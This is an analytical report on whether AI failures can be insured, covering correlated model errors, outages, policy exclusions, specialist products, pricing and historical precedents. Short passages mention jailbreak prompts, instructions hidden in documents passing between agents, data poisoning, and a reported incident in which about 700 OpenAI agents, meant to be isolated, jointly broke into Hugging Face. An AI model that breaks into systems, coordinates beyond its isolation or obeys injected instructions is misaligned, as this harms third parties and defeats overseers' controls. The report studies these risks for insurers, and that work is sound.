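Anthropic and OpenAI each diagnosed a fault of its own, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. Or people who could not use one service may have moved to another and overloaded it. If so, using one provider as a backup for another would link their failures, and the link would strengthen as more businesses did this.

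A longer record suggests that most disruptions are separate. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI service. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, counting each service separately, rose from six days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of those days and the other three services had 12 combined, so Claude was the only one disrupted on at least 27 days. The measure exaggerates the trend for a fast-growing service, because complaints rise with the number of users, but it still gives little sign that the providers are usually disrupted on the same days.

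### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Some weaknesses are common to nearly all language models. The same hostile prompt can bypass the safety limits of several models, and hidden instructions in a document can make an agent pass them on to other agents. An attacker might also poison training data that many developers use, or exploit a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Claims could then come from customers of every provider. According to Trout and colleagues, researchers have so far only demonstrated such attacks, and none has lasted or caused a major loss.

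Models can also share ordinary mistakes, and several studies have measured how often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

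| Study | What it measured | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Two wrong models choose the same wrong answer | 60 percent | 33 percent by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | Two wrong models choose the same wrong answer | 42 percent | 13 percent by chance |
| Kohli | All nine models are wrong | 5.1 percent | Under 0.1 percent if errors were independent |
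| Chen | All 67 models are wrong | 5.2 percent | 2.1 percent predicted from pairs of models |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |

Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors into a number of independent opinions. With k models and an average correlation of φ, the number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. The same formula applies to the variance of an insurance pool. If the yearly losses of nine providers' customers had the same correlation, spreading policies across all nine would reduce the variance only about as much as spreading them across two independent providers.

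Hard questions make every model more likely to fail, but Kohli finds that difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed, explains only a small part of the pattern of shared failures. Difficulty would matter in court because an error that a competent professional would also have made is usually not negligent.

Question format also affects the results. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. Businesses mostly use models for open-ended work, which is closer to the second test. However, the counts are small. Chen's 5.2 percent for mathematics comes from 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

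Chen also proves that, with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. This matters to anyone who estimates risk from claims data. The proof is general, but Chen's example has the same structure as the worked calculation, where the correlation between any two policies is only about 0.09 although all of them can fail in the same year.

### Does a second provider diversify?

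An insurer can choose to cover customers of different providers, but models from different companies seem to be only slightly less alike than models from the same company. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from one company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them. In Chen's smaller test of 15 models on a mixture of tasks, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers.

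Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may bring little benefit. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on statements that were true or false. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false statement is

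p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If each model wrongly accepts 20 percent of false statements, two models would both accept 9.8 percent at the first correlation, 8.2 percent at the second, and 4 percent if their errors were independent. In the actual data, shared errors fell only from 9.8 percent within families to 8.9 percent between them. With a second method of reading the models' judgments, they rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Both methods used simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Shared errors varied far more for other reasons, ranging from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs of models.

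Two other studies also found no clear reduction in shared errors from choosing more varied models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Google Gemma model shared more errors with Alibaba's large Qwen model than a smaller Qwen model did, contrary to the study's hypothesis, but it compared only a few models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected the 200 most diverse groups of models by a measure of how they produce text. Models in these groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than those in equally capable groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

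The evidence on whether models share errors is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, although eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors. Using two providers may therefore diversify risk much more for some kinds of work than for others.

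Language models tested on Colombian law often made the same mistakes, but they rarely all got the same question wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. If Colombia's law firms had been spread across all 15 models, there would have been few questions on which every firm got a wrong answer, though there could have been many on which most did.

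None of these experiments measures whether claims arrive in the same year. Suppose every model gives bad advice on the same 2 percent of questions. If customers ask those questions at random through the year, the errors produce a steady flow of claims that an insurer can predict and pool. The errors become a shared failure if many businesses face the same question at once, or if someone discovers an old mistake that all those businesses have made. For example, if the leading models all get a new tax rule wrong, thousands of accountants could file wrong returns in the same season, largely regardless of which provider they used.

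Hiring could produce a slower version of the same problem. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates for every job. But if the models were biased against the same group, the same people could bring discrimination claims against many unrelated employers.

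Spreading business across providers should therefore protect well against outages and bad updates, which usually start at one company. It protects much less against mistakes that models share, and these would undo much of the saving from using several providers in the worked calculation.

### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also fail together by influencing one another. Trout and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, when users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing Chat then found those posts in web searches, which made the persona easier to bring out in later conversations. In a later experiment, two agents received the same fraudulent message, and each correctly judged it fake. They took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently, which left them too confident about the safety of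 the system they supervised.

Neither example caused a large loss, and Trout and colleagues know of no multi-agent failure that has. Claims would be more likely where agents control money or goods. If many companies used agents to set prices or place orders, one agent's mistake could prompt the others to respond, and each company might owe compensation to its own customers or trading partners. Similar feedback between trading programs has caused sudden market crashes.

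In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. Because one company ran all the agents, an insurer would face one large claim instead of hundreds of small ones. Still, an underwriter should hesitate to treat agents as independent risks just because their developer meant to keep them apart.

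### Releases that help attackers

A new model can increase losses at many companies without having any defect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If criminals obtained a model with similar abilities, they could break into many companies in a short time. Those companies would claim on their cyber policies, and customers whose data leaked would sue them.

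This channel reaches businesses that use no AI. An insurer that counted the AI deployments it insures, or excluded AI failures from its policies, could still have every cyber policy exposed to the release. Insuring customers of different model providers would not reduce this exposure, since an attacker needs only one capable model.

Trout and colleagues report no major insured loss from such a release. The same abilities also help defenders, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in its Firefox browser. The danger is greatest after criminals first use a new ability and before most businesses have installed the patches. Small companies that update their software slowly may remain exposed longer than large companies that receive early warning.

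### A change in the law

Losses can rise together even if the AI systems fail independently. Suppose that 1 percent of policyholders harm someone each year, and that half of the victims can prove negligence. If an appeal court or a new statute removed the need to prove it, the insurer would have to pay nearly twice as many claims across all its policies, even though the systems were no more dangerous. Selling more policies of the same kind would not reduce this shared risk. Covering companies in several countries might, because courts and legislatures in different countries rarely change their rules at the same time.

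Such a change may also affect policies the insurer has already sold. If a policy covers harm that happened during the policy year, and a court applies its ruling to earlier events, the insurer may have to pay claims from years when it based premiums on the old law.

No ruling has yet had this effect on AI liability. The decision against Air Canada, for instance, came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. California's suit against OpenAI could matter more if it leads a higher court to decide what precautions a developer owes to outsiders. There is a precedent in American liability insurance, which nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of legal changes that insurers had not predicted, according to Trout and colleagues.

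### One event, several lines

Insurers usually price cyber, professional liability and general liability separately, and they hold less capital because they assume that bad years in one line seldom coincide with bad years in another. A single AI failure could undermine that assumption. For example, a faulty customer-service agent could leak personal records, give business clients wrong advice, and tell a customer to use a machine in a way that causes an injury. If the company using the agent had bought a $10 million policy in each line from the same insurer, the insurer could owe up to $30 million for one defect. If a thousand of the insurer's customers used the same agent, all three lines would have a bad year at the same time.

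The insurance industry has begun to map this dependence. The insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM describe four scenarios: a payment fraud using faked video or audio, a data breach, a defective AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. They expect each to involve different policies (Hinton 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). CyberCube has drawn up a table of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy, but left the cells blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wording (Hinton 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). Many insurers may not know how to fill them in, since most have not said in their regulatory filings whether they cover AI losses (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*).

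Insurance claims data reveal little about whether AI failures are shared. Businesses rank AI as their second-largest risk in an Allianz survey, but it is not among the 20 largest causes of insurance claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Allianz Commercial says that confirmed AI losses remain fairly low, but that insurers record many AI losses as cyber, directors' and officers' or product liability claims, and that most insurers cannot yet track the role of AI. A defect that led to 50 cyber claims and 50 professional liability claims might therefore appear in the records as 100 unrelated losses. A failure as large as CrowdStrike's would be hard to miss, but the lack of smaller shared losses in the data is only weak evidence that failures are independent.

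### Claims that arrive as investments fall

An AI disaster could also reduce the assets insurers use to pay claims. If a serious failure destroyed investors' trust in AI, shares in AI companies and their suppliers would fall just as claims arrived. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because investors would pull out of AI. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and no AI failure has yet had such an effect.

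An insurer's investments can expose it to AI even if it never chose to invest in AI. Tully and colleagues point out that the chipmaker Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company by 2025, so an ordinary stock index fund holds a good deal of AI-related stock. Regele and Gründl found that solvency rules limit an insurer's exposure to single companies but not to whole sectors. In the worked example where the insurer sells an ordinary line of insurance alongside its AI policies, claimants received 40 percent of what they were owed after a shared failure. If the insurer's assets also lost a fifth of their value, claimants would receive 32 percent.

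The connection can also run the other way. If AI shares fell because investors had paid too much for them, shareholders might sue companies that had exaggerated their use of AI, and directors' and officers' insurance would pay for some of those suits. Such suits are already increasing, according to Hinton's article on the Allianz report. A provider that ran out of money might also withdraw a model that thousands of businesses relied on.

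Liability insurers keep much of their money in government and corporate bonds, which would limit their investment losses. They are more exposed through reinsurance. An insurer counts the payments it expects from reinsurers among its assets, but if one failure hit many insurers, they would all claim from the same few reinsurers at once, and those reinsurers' investments would also have fallen.

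## Evidence from the insurance market: what is covered, excluded and charged

By late 2026, a few insurers were selling AI-specific policies with low limits, and many more had obtained permission to exclude AI from their ordinary liability policies. We would expect both if shared failures cost as much to insure as the worked calculation suggests. But insurers also have other reasons to avoid a new technology, so these moves alone don't confirm the calculation.

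### Fifty-five threats and twenty-six products

Leung and colleagues conducted the widest survey of what insurers offer. They listed 55 threats, such as hallucination, poisoned training data and faked video of executives, and 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products cover AI explicitly, six are older lines such as cyber and directors' and officers' insurance, and six are exclusions that an insurer can attach to a policy. Three people independently judged all 1,430 pairs of threat and product from public documents, using language models to help find sources. They discussed any disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they still disagreed.

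For 969 pairs they found no public position. Of the other 461, they counted 243 as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

A little over half of the visible positions are offers of cover, but this is not the share of businesses or losses covered, because a start-up's policy counts as much as a standard form that any American insurer can adopt. The policy sold by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) accounts for 44 of the covered pairs. The best-known exclusion, published by the data company Verisk, accounts for only three of the excluded pairs, because Leung and colleagues counted only the threats that its public wording directly names.

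They also counted a threat as covered if the seller's product page listed it. They had no access to signed policies, which may contain conditions missing from the product page, and they call their figure for cover an upper bound. They had no claims data either. Armilla and AIUC, two of the main specialists, had been selling this cover for less than two years, and the reinsurer Munich Re, which began selling it in 2018, does not publish its losses for the product.

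Older lines of insurance appear to cover much less. Jia and colleagues reproduce a table, adapted from the broker Aon, that shows how eight lines of business insurance treat 14 AI perils. Of the 112 combinations, the table marks 10 as available, 19 as limited and 83 as excluded unless the customer buys an extension. Many of the exclusions are simply the boundaries between lines, since nobody expects employment insurance to pay for a patent dispute. Eleven of the 14 perils have at least limited cover in some line. CSIS nevertheless presents the table as evidence that insurers are retreating.

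A companion study by most of the same team, *Coverage Without Casualties?* (2026), matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. As Leung and colleagues summarise it, the number of products covering a threat had little to do with how often the threat occurred. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes after a model is trained, but the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, and three products cover it. Drift may be under-recorded, because a slow decline in accuracy seldom makes the news. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because they can measure accuracy and write a target into the contract. Public incidents are not insurance claims, so the study does not show how often an insurer would have to pay or how much.

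### Hallucination passes, model concentration fails

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers: those that several products cover, those left mostly to silent coverage, those that insurers actively exclude, and those outside conventional private insurance. They treat exclusion as an insurer's choice, since other insurers often cover the same threat. They use the six tests from the first section to judge whether a threat is insurable.

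| Threat | Random | Measurable | Independent | Bounded loss | Affordable premium | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model drift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| False claims about a company's AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dependence on a few foundation models | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

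Of the threats they catalogue, they call only dependence on a few models a new problem for insurance. Intentional false statements have always been hard to insure, and better system design can reduce many of the other threats. But a customer can do little about a defect in a model that someone else trained, and one defect can affect every customer of that model.

A weakness of the table is that its first and last rows can describe the same event. Leung and colleagues' own example of a shared failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on a certain class of prompts. Each affected business would claim for hallucination, the threat that passes all six tests. Hallucinations are independent only when their causes are, and in the experiments described in the last section, even models from different companies often made the same mistakes. An insurer that sells hallucination cover to a thousand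 businesses therefore takes on some shared-failure risk, unless the policy excludes it.

None of the 26 products covers a whole portfolio against a failure shared by many deployments. Leung and colleagues found that individual policies from AIUC and the Lloyd's syndicate Apollo ibott, like standard cyber insurance, neither explicitly cover nor exclude such a failure. Insurers are trying to remove this kind of ambiguity from older policies, but some new ones still contain it for shared failures, where it could cost insurers most.

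### Exclusions

American insurers often build policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary. The office's generative-AI exclusions for general liability, including forms CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion but point out that it does not distinguish a chatbot that answers a question from an agent that spends a company's money. According to CSIS, the Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

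How much CG 40 47 excludes depends on how courts read the words "arising out of". Suppose a shop worker follows a cleaning schedule written by a chatbot, mixes the wrong chemicals and injures a customer. If a court reads the words broadly, the injury arises out of generative AI and the shop's general liability insurer owes nothing. A narrower reading would attribute the injury to careless cleaning, so the exclusion would not apply. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage.

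Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability insurance applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The word "alleged" means that a defendant may lose its coverage if a claimant mentions AI, rightly or wrongly. Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 threats as excluded under this form. Insurers of architects and engineers use exclusions aimed at AI-generated specifications, drawings and code, which remove 33 of the threats from coverage.

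CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) lists 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force in August. No admitted insurer (one that holds a state licence and files its forms with the regulator) offered replacement cover.

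These figures are a better measure of what insurers are permitted to exclude than of what they actually exclude. The newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, one of the companies that filed, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion and wanted the option for later. A database record might also apply to one customer or to thousands. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard, in which most insurers were still silent about AI.

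Even so, insurers seem to be moving toward excluding AI. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked theirs. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, so it benefits if insurers think they lack it. But Kenneally had already found in *Artificial Insurance* (2026) that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave businesses exposed to significant harms specific to AI.

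Brokers, who earn money when customers buy cover, have objected to the broadest AI exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

### What specialists sell

A business that loses cover under its ordinary policies can try to buy it back from a specialist.

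| Product | On sale since | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed target |
| AXA XL endorsement to cyber policies | October 2024 | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, and breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Legal costs and damages from model errors, hallucinations and regulatory violations |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Harm by AI agents, including hallucination, infringement and data leaks |
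| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits against medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI |

The highest published limits are $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC. Trout and colleagues estimate that these limits are one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest businesses will need, and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own safety standard. Munich Re examines each model and bases its price on the measured error rate.

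According to CSIS, AXA XL's endorsement protects companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. It therefore leaves out most of the businesses that would make claims if a frontier model failed.

Some insurers are adding AI cover while others withdraw it. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March, and the People's Insurance Company of China is piloting a policy that covers infringement and reputational damage caused by AI-generated content.

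Fewer companies bear the risk than there are brands selling cover. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies on behalf of insurers that supply the capital. In Leung and colleagues' list, Munich Re or a subsidiary backs three of the 14 explicit products, and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer backs at least two. A business and its supplier could buy from different specialists and still depend on the same insurer after a shared failure.

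Low limits also protect an insurer from a shared failure less than they seem to, because they cap what it owes each customer and the total still grows with the number of customers. A thousand customers with $50 million limits could together claim $50 billion, roughly the amount above which Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover.

They therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that begin in an upstream model, including losses from its outages, systematic defects and hallucinations. In the worked calculation, this would remove the shared failure and leave the independent ones, so the price in a very large pool would drop from 0.041 to 0.010. But the exclusion might remove many of the hallucinations that a business bought its policy to cover, because hallucinations usually start in the upstream model.

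Such an exclusion would be difficult to apply because an adjuster would have to decide whether a false answer came from the model or from the instructions, documents and software the customer had added. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompt on the bare model, and checking any extra training and the documents the system retrieved. These checks could be impossible without good logs, and the adjuster might be unable to rerun the prompt if the provider had retired that version of the model.

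### What model providers hold

The providers themselves have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported on 8 October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon, and CSIS still gave that figure in its 2026 report. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. Anthropic has reportedly used some of its own funds for the settlement, though EconoFact notes that the amount is unclear.

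Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, but it doesn't by itself pool risk with other companies, because all its risk comes from its owner. If OpenAI's captive had to pay a large claim, it would be paying with OpenAI's money.

Kevin Kalinich's remark about 1,000 or 10,000 losses, mentioned in the first section, helps to explain the shortage. In a Financial Times article of 22 November 2025, *Insurers retreat from AI cover*, he said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company whose AI had gone wrong, and contrasted this with losses on that scale.

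This distinction depends on how well the insurer can know its worst case. The total alone cannot explain it, since a thousand losses of $500,000 also come to $500 million. The policy limit caps what the insurer could owe one customer, so it knows that worst case in advance. But when thousands of customers are affected across several lines, many of them under silent coverage, the insurer may not know how many would claim or under which policies.

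Leung and colleagues and CSIS both quote Kalinich, who also co-authored the report by Trout and colleagues, so these works do not provide three independent opinions. Kalinich's statement that the capacity does not exist is still informative, because a broker has a strong incentive to place large policies.

### A premium formula with one term missing

Trout and colleagues offer a formula for pricing a policy on an AI agent:

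premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, which an underwriter can estimate from past cases and from attempts to make the system misbehave. The underwriter can estimate probability from tests of how often the system fails in normal use, and exposure from usage, such as the number of requests sent to the model. The system and sector terms adjust the result for the safeguards in place and the industry. The profit margin is a share of the premium.

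Trout and colleagues don't explain how to calculate the accumulation loading, the part of the price meant to cover shared failures. They write that it is the most uncertain part of the price and the one where conventional actuarial methods help least, and they hope risk-modelling firms will provide the numbers. For now, they think the risk is low or that exclusions can manage it.

In the worked calculation, the expected loss was about 0.011 per policy and the square-root price in a large pool was 0.041, so the loading would be about 3.8 with no separate profit margin. The five pricing rules that gave the same premium for the motor book imply loadings from 1.06 to 9.2. Without knowing the right loading, an underwriter could measure every other term perfectly and still set a premium several times too high or too low.

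Multiplying by the loading can also lead an insurer to undercharge its most careful customers. Suppose better safeguards halve a customer's own failure rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With the loading fixed at 3.8, the premium would fall by nearly half, to about 0.023. But safeguards at one company don't make the shared model any safer, and the square-root rule gives a price of 0.036, so the insurer would be undercharging that customer by more than a third.

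This limits how far insurance can reward safety. Trout and colleagues want meaningful discounts for good safeguards, and cite discounts of up to 25 percent in cyber insurance and price differences of up to about 40 percent in nuclear insurance. In the worked calculation, a customer that eliminated every failure of its own would justify a discount of only 23 percent, because the rest of the premium covers the shared failure. Insurers could avoid discounting too much by charging for accumulation separately from the customer's own failures. The accumulation charge could also vary with the insurer's existing business, since a new customer that shares a provider with existing customers adds more to the insurer's worst-year losses than one that uses a different provider.

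### What customers say they would pay

In the February 2025 survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 90 percent of respondents saw a need for insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for explicit cover. The share willing to pay this much was over 70 percent among medium-sized and large firms and under 40 percent among firms with fewer than 50 employees.

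The sample leans towards likely buyers, because everyone in it already used generative AI at work and had recently bought or renewed business insurance. People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. Many of these firms believed they already had cover, so it is hard to know what they thought the extra money would buy.

Distortion pricing sets the price as a multiple of the expected loss from AI, while the survey asked about a percentage of the existing premium, so the two cannot be compared directly. For example, a company that pays $100,000 a year for liability insurance might be willing to pay $10,000 more. At the large-pool prices in the worked calculation, $10,000 buys $1 million of cover without the shared failure, or about $240,000 with it. Whether that is a good offer depends on how much cover the company needs, and the published results do not tie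 the 10 percent to any amount of cover.

A company might therefore pay 10 percent more to cover everyday AI claims but refuse to pay four times as much per dollar of cover to include a rare disaster, or it might gladly pay that too. Leung and colleagues' claim that no plausible buyer would pay for the largest correlated loss remains an assumption until somebody quotes customers prices with and without cover for that loss.

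The worldwide market for AI insurance is likely to be small compared with the largest losses. Jia and colleagues cite a Deloitte prediction that it could bring in $4.7 billion a year in premiums by 2032. A shared failure that cost insurers $50 billion would use up more than ten years of those premiums, even if they paid no other claims.

### What the exclusions prove

The exclusions are much broader than concern about shared failures requires. An insurer might well stop covering AI if it had to charge a very high price for shared failures and doubted that customers would pay it. But independent AI failures are cheap to pool, so an insurer worried only about shared ones could exclude those and cover the rest. Verisk's form would also exclude a defamation claim over one company's chatbot, even though such a claim doesn't affect other policyholders. Insurers could argue that adjusters can't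 reliably tell the two kinds of failure apart, so excluding both is the only safe way to exclude shared failures.

A lack of data would produce the same exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and reported that most answers were based on opinion, because underwriters often did not know whether a customer used AI. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. CSIS quotes both. An insurer without this data would have reason to worry about ambiguity and the winner's curse even if every failure were independent.

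Customers also know more than insurers about how they use AI. Jia and colleagues found that demand for cover was higher among firms that used generative AI often or had already suffered a serious failure. This suggests adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy and raise the cost for everyone else. An insurer can exclude AI from its standard policy and send such customers to specialists that inspect their systems.

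Jia and colleagues rated generative AI against nine traditional tests of insurability and found that it failed three: maximum possible loss, average loss, and the information gap between customer and insurer. Only the maximum loss has much to do with shared failures, since the other two would be obstacles even for a pool of unrelated businesses.

Ordinary claims are increasing as well. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, found that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI was almost eleven times as high by 2025 as in 2021, and had more than doubled in the last year. An insurer that priced its policies before this growth may add an exclusion simply because its expected losses have risen.

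Insurers have a further motive to exclude AI because they remember silent cyber, when they paid for computer attacks under policies that never mentioned them. Excluding a risk from general policies can also be a first step towards selling cover for it separately. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from customers who want the lost cover back, according to Trout and colleagues. On this view, the exclusions show that insurers want to cover AI risk under a separate policy at a price they choose, not that they consider it uninsurable.

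Exclusions are consistent with all of these explanations, so counting them cannot help us choose between them. Changes in the specialist market could be better evidence. If missing information is the main obstacle, specialists should raise their limits as they inspect more systems and gain experience. Armilla's increase to $25 million within nine months of its launch is consistent with this, although a limit per customer is weak evidence of how much risk the whole portfolio holds. If shared failures are the main obstacle, inspections will not help much, and insurers will start to cap their total exposure to each model provider or explicitly exclude provider-wide events. Leung and colleagues expect such caps and exclusions to appear before any larger arrangement.

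An insurer can set such a cap only if it knows which models its customers use. Trout and colleagues still list tracking AI exposure across the portfolio as something insurers and reinsurers should do. An insurer that hasn't tracked its exposure may have good reasons to exclude AI, but it can't have worked out what a shared failure would cost it.

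## Evidence from earlier catastrophes, and arrangements proposed for AI

Insurers have faced risks before that they could not pool in the usual way. Each time, someone changed one of the factors that determine the price of cover: how much the losses depend on one another, how large they can grow, what assets back the policies, or how much the capital costs. Proposals for AI borrow from nearly all of these precedents. But an arrangement that worked for ships or reactors may have a different effect, or none, when the risk comes from a model that many deployments share.

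### Exclusions and limits

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine into company networks around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. According to CSIS, Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the two sides settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's supreme court was to hear the case.

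Well before then, from July 2019, Lloyd's directed its syndicates, the groups that underwrite in its market, to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. It phased the rule in from January 2020. Some customers lost cover they thought they had, but they could now see the gap and buy a separate cyber policy. CSIS wants American regulators to set a similar deadline for AI in each line of insurance.

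The market for separate cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Insurers cover ordinary breaches and ransomware but still struggle with attacks that hit many policyholders at once. In a public comment to the US Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that private reinsurers cannot remove the constraints on cyber insurance and asks for a separate federal reinsurance program. The cyber precedent is therefore encouraging for everyday AI claims but much less so for shared failures. Excluding shared failures from a policy lowers the premium only because the policyholder then bears those losses.

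The American liability crisis of the mid-1980s came partly from changes in the law. Courts had widened companies' responsibility for pollution and defective products, sometimes for harm done decades earlier, which raised the cost of both old and new policies. Falling interest rates and years of low premiums worsened the crisis, and economists still disagree about how much each cause mattered. By 1986 many towns, day-care centres and manufacturers could not find affordable cover.

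Insurers responded by excluding almost all pollution claims and by selling policies that cover only claims made during the policy year. They can reprice these policies at renewal, so they lose less from any one ruling, but the claims still depend on one another as much as before. In 1986, Congress made it easier for businesses in the same trade to insure one another through companies they own, called risk retention groups.

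### Mutuals

Shipowners had done much the same thing 130 years earlier. According to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026), a British law of 1854 exposed them to claims over injured crew, passengers and other people's property, which marine insurers did not want to cover. In 1855 a group of owners founded the first club to insure one another. Twelve Protection and Indemnity (P&I) clubs now cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They are mutuals, owned by their policyholders, and they share large claims in layers. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out the current layers.

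| Part of one claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further reinsurance cover |

The clubs can pool these claims because ships usually run aground one at a time. For most causes, the reinsurers will pay up to the limit for every ship, however many have accidents in a year. They make an exception for malicious cyberattacks and pandemics, because these could hit many ships at once. Claims above $750 million from those causes fall under separate covers that limit the total payout, according to West P&I, another of the clubs.

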